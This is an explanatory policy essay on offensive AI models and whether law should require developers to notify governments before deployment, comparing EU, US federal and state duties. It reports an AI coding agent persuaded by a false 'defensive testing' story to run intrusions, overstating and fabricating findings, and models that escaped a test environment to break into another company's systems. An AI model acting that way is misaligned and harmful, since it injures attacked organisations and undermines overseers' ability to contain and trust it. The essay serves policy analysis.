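# Offensive AI as a legal category: capability thresholds and the duty to notify before deployment

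## Background: AI models that can hack, and what advance notice is for

Offensive AI here means a model or system that can find flaws in software, exploit them, or carry an intrusion into a computer network through several steps. The term sometimes also covers autonomous weapons and influence operations, which raise separate legal questions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft by two University of Surrey academics, reports that until 2025 people who misused language models mostly used them for assistance, such as writing better phishing messages and producing malware faster. By the spring of 2026, a few companies had models that could do much of a skilled intruder's work with little human help. Lawmakers began to ask whether the law should treat such models as a separate category and require developers to notify the government before deploying them.

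### How an intrusion proceeds

An intruder often begins with a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. To use the mistake, the intruder needs an exploit, which is an input or piece of code that turns it into a result, such as a crash or the power to run commands on someone else's machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, distinguishes between finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The distinction matters because the evidence of a recent leap in AI capability is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

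Once inside one machine, the intruder looks around, collects passwords and other credentials, and uses them to move to other machines until they can get to the data or controls they came for. Many intrusions don't require finding a new vulnerability. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers do not know about. Once they publish a fix, the flaw becomes an N-day, and attackers can still exploit it on any machine whose owner has not installed the fix. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the delay between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap", and point out that attackers can use the patch itself to find the flaw.

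In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the first publicly known case of an AI system doing most of an intruder's work. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In Woodward and Rogoyski's retelling, the operators wrapped a commercial coding agent in their own control software, persuaded it that it was doing defensive testing, and left it an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. The agent scouted targets, found and exploited flaws, gathered credentials, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also overstated some findings and made up others, so people had to check its work.

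That still falls well short of the worst case. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* distinguishes AI that assists an operator from AI that plans and runs a whole operation. To fall in the second category, it says, a system must match what tens of experienced hackers could do over several months with a budget of at least a million dollars. Extrapolating from trends up to early 2026, the article considers such systems possible before the end of the decade.

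### Model, harness, safeguards, weights

The operators attacked those thirty organisations with a commercial model and software they had built for it, and a drafter needs separate terms for these parts. A model is a huge file of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training. On its own, it turns text into more text. A harness is the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, so that it can run a program, read the result and try something else. Safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. They include training it to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and identity checks. Safeguards don't remove the underlying ability, and in 2025 a cover story was enough to get past them.

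A developer who releases open weights gives up most of these controls, because anyone can run and alter the model on their own machines. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, observes that open-weight models either lack constraints or have ones that users can easily remove. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, its safeguards did not keep it from attempting offensive operations.

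The same weights can therefore run in a closely monitored service or on a server the developer doesn't control. A duty that applies to the model covers both cases, but it treats the monitored service as strictly as the downloadable weights. A duty that applies to the whole system, including its harness and safeguards, matches what users can access on the day of the notice, but may fit poorly a month later if someone has built a better harness.

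### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought the question to governments. The company announced the model on April 7, 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

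In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which makes it harder for legal drafters to identify offensive AI by its purpose.

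These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and Epoch AI set out to check them. It pooled about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. The evidence that the model is better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and the same money spent on older models might have found many of the same flaws. The model found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was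 most concerned about the model's capacity to build exploits and join them into complete attacks, rather than its capacity to find flaws.

Instead of a general release, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their code first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations. Since October, vetted security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to the company's strongest models.

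The episode shows why it matters to specify whether "deployment" means internal, limited or public deployment. Anthropic first deployed Mythos Preview internally, using it to look for flaws. Limited deployment followed, with many partners using the model for several weeks before the announcement. The company planned no public deployment, so a duty to notify before public release would not have covered the model that prompted the debate. Internal use can also do harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped a supposedly isolated environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some lawmakers want to cover the earlier stages. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment.

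### Why defenders want the same ability

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. A report of a flaw is of little use until someone shows that the flaw is real, and a working exploit is good proof. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, which saves time for the people who sort through bug reports. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements that make the model better at patching vulnerabilities also make it better at exploiting them. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 22, 2026), Mozilla's trial of Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 turned up 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla then repaired. Opus 4.6 had helped it find less than a tenth of that number in Firefox 148.

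Fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and detect crashes, are a precedent. Security people once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but the same tools are now used to protect much of the world's open-source code. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to "eventually" benefit defenders in the same way, but concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. CSIS, which does not sell a model, also expects severe vulnerability until defenders have fully deployed their own AI tools.

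Drafters cannot simply ban AI models' ability to hack, because defenders use the same ability. A safeguard that blocks an attacker's request will often block the same request from a hospital's security team, and Anthropic runs a verification programme so that professionals can make requests its filters would otherwise block.

### Four legal tools

Washington reacted quickly. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest banks in April. Over the next two months, the administration considered several kinds of rules, and people on all sides used the terms for them loosely.

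Transparency laws require developers to publish information such as safety plans or test results. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, discusses the implementation of one such law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Because attackers can also read a public report, it cannot safely include the details that a security agency would most like to have.

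Notification requires the developer to tell an authority about a model by a set time, but not to get its approval. Preclearance forbids release until the authority approves, and licensing is its standing form. If the authority doesn't respond, the developer can release the model on the appointed day under notification but not under preclearance. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, was describing preclearance when he suggested in May that AI models should reach the public only after proof of safety, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that other officials wanted a form of notification in which the government would get new models first but have no power to block them.

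Bills can mix the two. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

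Prohibition forbids a model or a use outright. Just Security doubts that a blanket ban on highly autonomous hacking agents could succeed, because states want them too much and past attempts at arms control in cyberspace made little progress. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with Congress contains a narrower prohibition. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

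Preclearance gives the state real power to slow deployment, and its opponents object to the consequences of using it. On May 21, President Trump called off the signing of a first executive order, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Executive Order 14409, which followed on June 2, is voluntary and expressly disclaims licensing, but practice has since moved toward it. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. A drafter who wants only notification should therefore specify what the authority may not do.

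### What notice buys

The first purpose of advance notice is to give software makers time to patch. By convention, whoever discovers a flaw gives them about 90 days before publishing it. About six weeks into Glasswing, the progress report estimated that Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic adds that much of the 90 days remained and that its count probably missed some fixes made without an announcement, so the ratio makes progress look worse than it was. Even so, a month's notice would be long enough to fix a typical serious bug but far too short to clear the whole backlog.

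A notice also doesn't list software flaws, so it helps defenders only if someone gives them the model or its findings during the notice period. Each fix they publish then opens a new patch gap. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on company research in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Owners who install a fix late may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

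Notice can also give early warning to the people who run banks, water systems and power grids. Anthropic says it was already in talks with US officials when it announced Mythos Preview. With a duty to notify, such talks would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill. Notice of one company's model can also warn of similar models from others, since Anthropic expected in June that many rivals would have comparable ones within six to twelve months. Open-weight developers had not caught up by July, when Kimi K3 failed to reach the most severe outcome on any of 41 test flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of twenty.

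Lastly, advance notice gives regulators information they cannot easily get otherwise. The American AI Security Act would require developers to hand over details of training, safety tests and deployment plans. Government may not be able to use these details, because few people have the technical knowledge and, according to CSIS, almost all of them work in the private sector.

Advance notice doesn't fix anything by itself, and a developer who has given it may release the model even if the authority objects. Notice does little about a foreign state's own models or about weights that are already public. A filing also would not have kept OpenAI's models inside their test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski consider containment failures a substantial share of the near-term risk, and they criticize regulators for focusing mainly on the terms of public release.

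### The drafting questions

Whoever drafts a notification law, or has to judge one, faces these questions, and the answer to each narrows the next:

1. Which duties do the European Union and the United States already impose?
2. What can a drafter learn from the closest existing category, the "covered frontier model" of Executive Order 14409?
3. What separates offensive AI from a general-purpose model that happens to be very good at code?
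4. Should the duty begin at a stated level of ability (a capability threshold), at a stated amount of calculation in training (a compute threshold), or at some combination?
5. Which test decides whether a model has crossed the line?
6. How can the testers keep that test from misleading them, causing harm or going out of date?
7. Who must tell whom, at which stage of deployment, and what must the notice contain?
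8. How does the duty reach open-weight, foreign and modified models?
9. What may the government do once it has the notice in hand?

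## Take stock of the duties that already exist in the European Union and the United States

European law already requires developers of the most powerful models to notify a public authority, sometimes before training begins, but they don't need the authority's approval to go ahead. The notice covers the model's size and general ability and need not mention hacking. California and New York rely mostly on published reports and incident reports. A new law on offensive AI would apply to many of the same companies, so its drafter needs to know what these duties already produce.

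An incident report can give an authority the details that a public report has to leave out, but only after something has gone wrong. Notice before release can provide those details while defenders still have time to patch.

### The EU notice: early, and mostly about compute

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A provider is a company that places a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, places a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

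The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full range of abilities only after it is on the market. As a starting approximation, the Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

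A definition that compares a model with the best general-purpose models works poorly for offensive AI. A model that can break into a hospital's network today might fall behind the best models in two years, but it would be just as dangerous to the hospital. The compute presumption would still cover the model if it was trained with enough compute.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The recital's examples are the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Cyber capability is not among these examples, though autonomy and tools matter a great deal in an intrusion.

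The European Commission's *Article 52* confirms that the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the high-impact condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted clause can make the deadline months earlier. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press article, quotes the Commission's reasoning that companies plan large training runs and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can foresee crossing the threshold. Notice can therefore be due before training starts.

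The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, this includes the estimated compute and the method of estimating it. At the planning stage there is no finished model to test for hacking, so a security agency that read the notice would learn that a large model was coming, but not whether it could write exploits.

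A provider can argue in its notice that the model does not present systemic risk despite its compute. The additional duties end when the European Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider therefore gains little by filing a weak argument to delay the duties.

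The Act covers only general-purpose models. PPC Land reports that under the guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech competently is not general-purpose, even if its training used a lot of compute. By the same reasoning, a model that could only write exploits would seem to be exempt from the notice requirement. This gap is small for now, since Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning, but it would matter if developers began to train specialised models.

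The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended parts of the Act in July, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Articles 51 and 52. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

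### What the Code of Practice adds on hacking

The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these four obligations in its account of the Act, and none is specific to offensive cyber capability. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts, is more detailed. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

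They define it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. A model could do this by making attacks much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out, or by greatly increasing the damage attacks could do. Their examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling, which cover most of the steps of an intrusion.

For cyber offence, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that failed to draw out the model's best performance. But each signatory chooses where its tiers begin, so two signatories could put the same model in different tiers.

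The signatory's general safety framework must also estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives the framework unredacted. The estimate is in effect a forecast of offensive cyber capability, and no other duty considered here gives a regulator one. A signatory may express the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, so it may be too imprecise for anyone to prepare for a particular release.

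Information about a particular model arrives later, in a Model Report. The report must include:

- all results of relevant evaluations, with an account of how the company conducted them and drew out the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability
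- a description of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable but need not include the full test results.

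Suppose a company new to the code released a model in the EU on Monday, November 2, 2026. It would have to complete its framework by October 19 and give the AI Office access to it within five business days, by October 26. The Model Report would be due on November 2, or on November 23 with the maximum delay. The AI Office could therefore get the detailed cyber results three weeks after the public got the model. That schedule may be adequate for supervising a company, but it gives the owners of vulnerable software no time to prepare before the release.

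The Commission's FAQ defines placing a model on the market as first making it available on the EU market, whether through a download, a cloud service or some other means. This includes internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. A release limited to selected partners in the EU would therefore probably count. A company that used a model only for its own research might have no Model Report to file.

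Companies don't have to sign the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, is on the list. Non-signatories have the same four obligations under the Act but may show compliance by other means. The Act does not require them to use the code's cyber tiers or its reporting schedule.

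### Executive Order 14110: a cyber definition with a compute trigger

The United States once had a federal reporting duty for AI models that explicitly covered hacking. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the category of "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be broadly applicable, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify to do so. One example of such a task was enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities.

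But a company could not tell from this definition when to report, because the order gave no test for a powerful cyber operation. It left the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it, so whether a model had to be reported still depended on these compute thresholds.

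Companies had to tell the federal government what training they were doing or planning, who possessed the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models performed in adversarial safety tests. The government could therefore learn about a model well before its release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order's definition still comes closer to describing offensive AI than any other in an American reporting duty, but it never became a capability threshold because nobody turned it into a test.

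### California: publish before release, report after harm

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

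*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer. Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have annual revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates.

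A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or at deployment. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The developer does not have to send the report to an authority and can publish it on the day of release. It may redact what it must to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, and these redactions could include the details of a dangerous cyber capability.

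The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. This exception can be hard to apply, as with the partners who used Mythos Preview for several weeks before its announcement. The report was not yet due if they were mainly evaluating the model, but it probably was if they were mainly using it to repair their own software.

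Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also engage in one of several kinds of conduct during that incident, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The statutory text requires both the scale of harm and one of these kinds of conduct, although *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists them as if any one were enough.

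This definition leaves out much plausible cyber harm. In the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, people directed Claude and had to check its work, so a company could argue that such an attack had meaningful human oversight, however much damage it caused. A thousand separate ransomware attacks costing $2 million each would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach $1 billion.

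An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk and excluded models below the compute threshold. Large developers must still publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The companies set these thresholds themselves, as in the EU code, and crossing one doesn't require them to notify anyone.

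A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. A summary could reach the state before a model's public release, but its timing depends on that schedule, not on the release or on what the model can do.

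Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

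The EU and California differ more in how they define a reportable incident than in their deadlines. When OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the incident resembled the cyberattacks that the EU code covers. In California it would count as a critical safety incident only if it had caused bodily injury or catastrophic harm, or if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A developer's model could therefore break into another company's network without the developer having to report it to the state.

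### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum compared California's SB 53 with the New York bill as it stood in 2025, when harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Later amendments brought the Act close to SB 53, with the same threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois SB 315 also sets its threshold at 50 casualties or $1 billion. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. That deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but the report still comes after the incident.

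These figures help identify the worst outcomes, but a drafter can't use them as they stand to decide when notice is due. They describe harm, and a developer testing a new model observes only what the model can do. To predict whether a successful exploit would cause a billion dollars in damage, someone has to estimate who will use the model, what they will attack and how quickly the victims will recover.

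### Is there already a cyber trigger?

None of the duties in the table requires a developer to notify an authority before deployment because a test has shown that its model can hack.

| Duty | Who is covered | Trigger | What goes to whom | When | Role of cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Providers of general-purpose models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the condition, to the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will | None by name |
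| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Placing the model on the EU market | Model Report with test results, to the AI Office | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later | Mandatory risk category with measurable tiers |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Companies developing or planning dual-use foundation models | 10^26 operations for most models | Training plans, security measures and test results, to the federal government | On an ongoing basis | In the definition, but not the working trigger |
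| SB 53, transparency report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Report to the public, with risk summaries from large developers | Before or at deployment | Through the definition of catastrophic risk |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Confidential summary, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Through the definition of catastrophic risk |
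| SB 53, incident report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | Description of the incident, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | Mainly when an attack causes catastrophic harm |
| RAISE Act, incident report | Large developers | Safety incident | Report to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | Through the definition of catastrophic risk |

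The nearest exception is Article 52, which ties the notice to high-impact capabilities. Evaluators can assess these with benchmarks, and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. A provider whose model matched the world's best with less than 10^25 FLOP would still have to notify the Commission. But the test measures general ability. The Commission's FAQ also describes this route as the "compute threshold condition", which suggests that compute will decide most cases.

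Two models that are equally good at writing exploits can face different duties. If the first used 3 × 10^25 FLOP in training, its provider would have to notify the Commission, but the model would fall below the thresholds in California and New York. If the second used 5 × 10^24 FLOP and is mediocre at everything except code, it would fall below all the compute thresholds, and no notice would be due in the EU unless the Commission designated it. To do so, the Commission would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which would be difficult because the model is mediocre outside code.

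The EU already has most parts of a cyber notification duty, but they are in separate places. Article 52 sets a deadline and an authority to receive notifications, and the code sets measurable cyber tiers, but reaching a tier does not start the deadline. Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, so it might be able to add a cyber test without reopening the whole Act. The test would still have to fit a definition based on the most advanced general-purpose models. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 defines its category by a test of cyber capability, but participation is voluntary.

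## Study the closest existing case: the US "covered frontier model"

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sorts AI models by how well they can hack. Developers whose models pass a government test can choose to give officials access before other organisations get it. The test is classified, and the White House has withheld the framework that carries out the order. Outsiders therefore know the system mainly from the order's text, leaks to the press and two cases in June when the government stepped in over a new model.

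### Testing agreements and an earlier draft

The federal government could already examine models before their release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests them by agreement with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new agreements. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), the companies promised early access to their most advanced models so that CAISI could assess cybersecurity and other national security risks. These agreements need no capability threshold, because each company gives access to its most advanced models, but they don't cover developers that haven't signed.

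The White House considered other designs that spring. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) describes a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, but not those sold only to private customers. A draft executive order reportedly gave the government up to 90 days of access before release, about as long as software makers usually get to fix a flaw. Trump called off the May signing, and the final order cut the limit to 30 days.

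### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the system. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

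Clause 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The clause gives no number for the threshold and doesn't describe the dangerous ability, so it's unclear whether it would cover a model that finds flaws but can't exploit them.

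The clause uses "classified" to describe the benchmarking process and does not specify whether the threshold is also secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A legislature could therefore keep most of clause 3(a) and still publish the threshold.

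Under clause 3(b)(i), developers can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. This lets a company get an answer before it promises customers a release date. But the developer has to start the process, and the clause doesn't provide for a developer that never asks.

Clause 3(b)(ii) lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many summaries, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe this as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected partners on March 1, 2027, and to the public on May 1, the order's wording would let government access begin on January 30. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, access could not begin until April 1, a month after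 the partners received the model. The order's wording would also cover a model that, like Mythos Preview, goes only to partners.

The 30-day period limits the government's access. The clause doesn't require officials to finish a review in that time, and it doesn't cover what happens if they find something alarming on the last day. It does require protections for the developer, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and limits on how the government may use what it receives.

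Clause 3(b)(iii) has the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but the order has no criteria for choosing them. Section 2 provides some of the support defenders would need. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and it directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These provisions could get the model or its findings to defenders, which notice alone doesn't do.

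Clause 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority to require a licence, but the clause doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer couldn't sue under it to hold officials to the 30 days.

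The president gave up little by including clause 3(c). A Just Security article on the order argues that he could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and the order invokes none.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the government took two Anthropic models off the market by another route. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Claude Fable 5, according to Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

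A few days later, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. An export rule against foreign users could also have closed the model to Americans if Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, but this is an inference.

Accounts give little detail about why the restriction was imposed or how it ended. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a technology think tank post, attributes it to security fears. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Neither Forlini nor De Mooy identifies the export provision, the evidence behind its use or the conditions for lifting the restriction.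 Another developer would therefore have had little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment.

The restriction came from export law, so clause 3(c) did not prevent it. A statute meant to create only a notification duty would have to explicitly address powers under other laws, for example by requiring the government to name the law it is using and give its reasons.

Next, OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities before the launch. At their request, it released the model first, on June 26, to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, reports that the federal government had vetted these partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on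 July 8, and it took place the next day.

The public therefore waited thirteen days longer than the partners. Clause 3(b)(ii) doesn't limit that interval, because its 30 days end when the partners get the model. A drafter who copied the clause would limit only the wait before partners get access, leaving the additional wait for the public unlimited. OpenAI also had no published procedure to follow, because the order's framework wasn't due until August.

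### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The order doesn't require the framework to be secret, but a White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone.

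People briefed at the White House described some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". If that is right, the framework departs from the order in two ways. First, a model that passes the NSA's hacking test would fall outside the category if its developer released the weights. Second, "state of the art" is a relative standard, so a model can drop out of the category when more capable models appear, as it can under the European definition.

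Axios also reports that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. This means testers examine nearly the same model that users will get, but the government may learn of a dangerous ability only after the developer has been using the model internally for some time.

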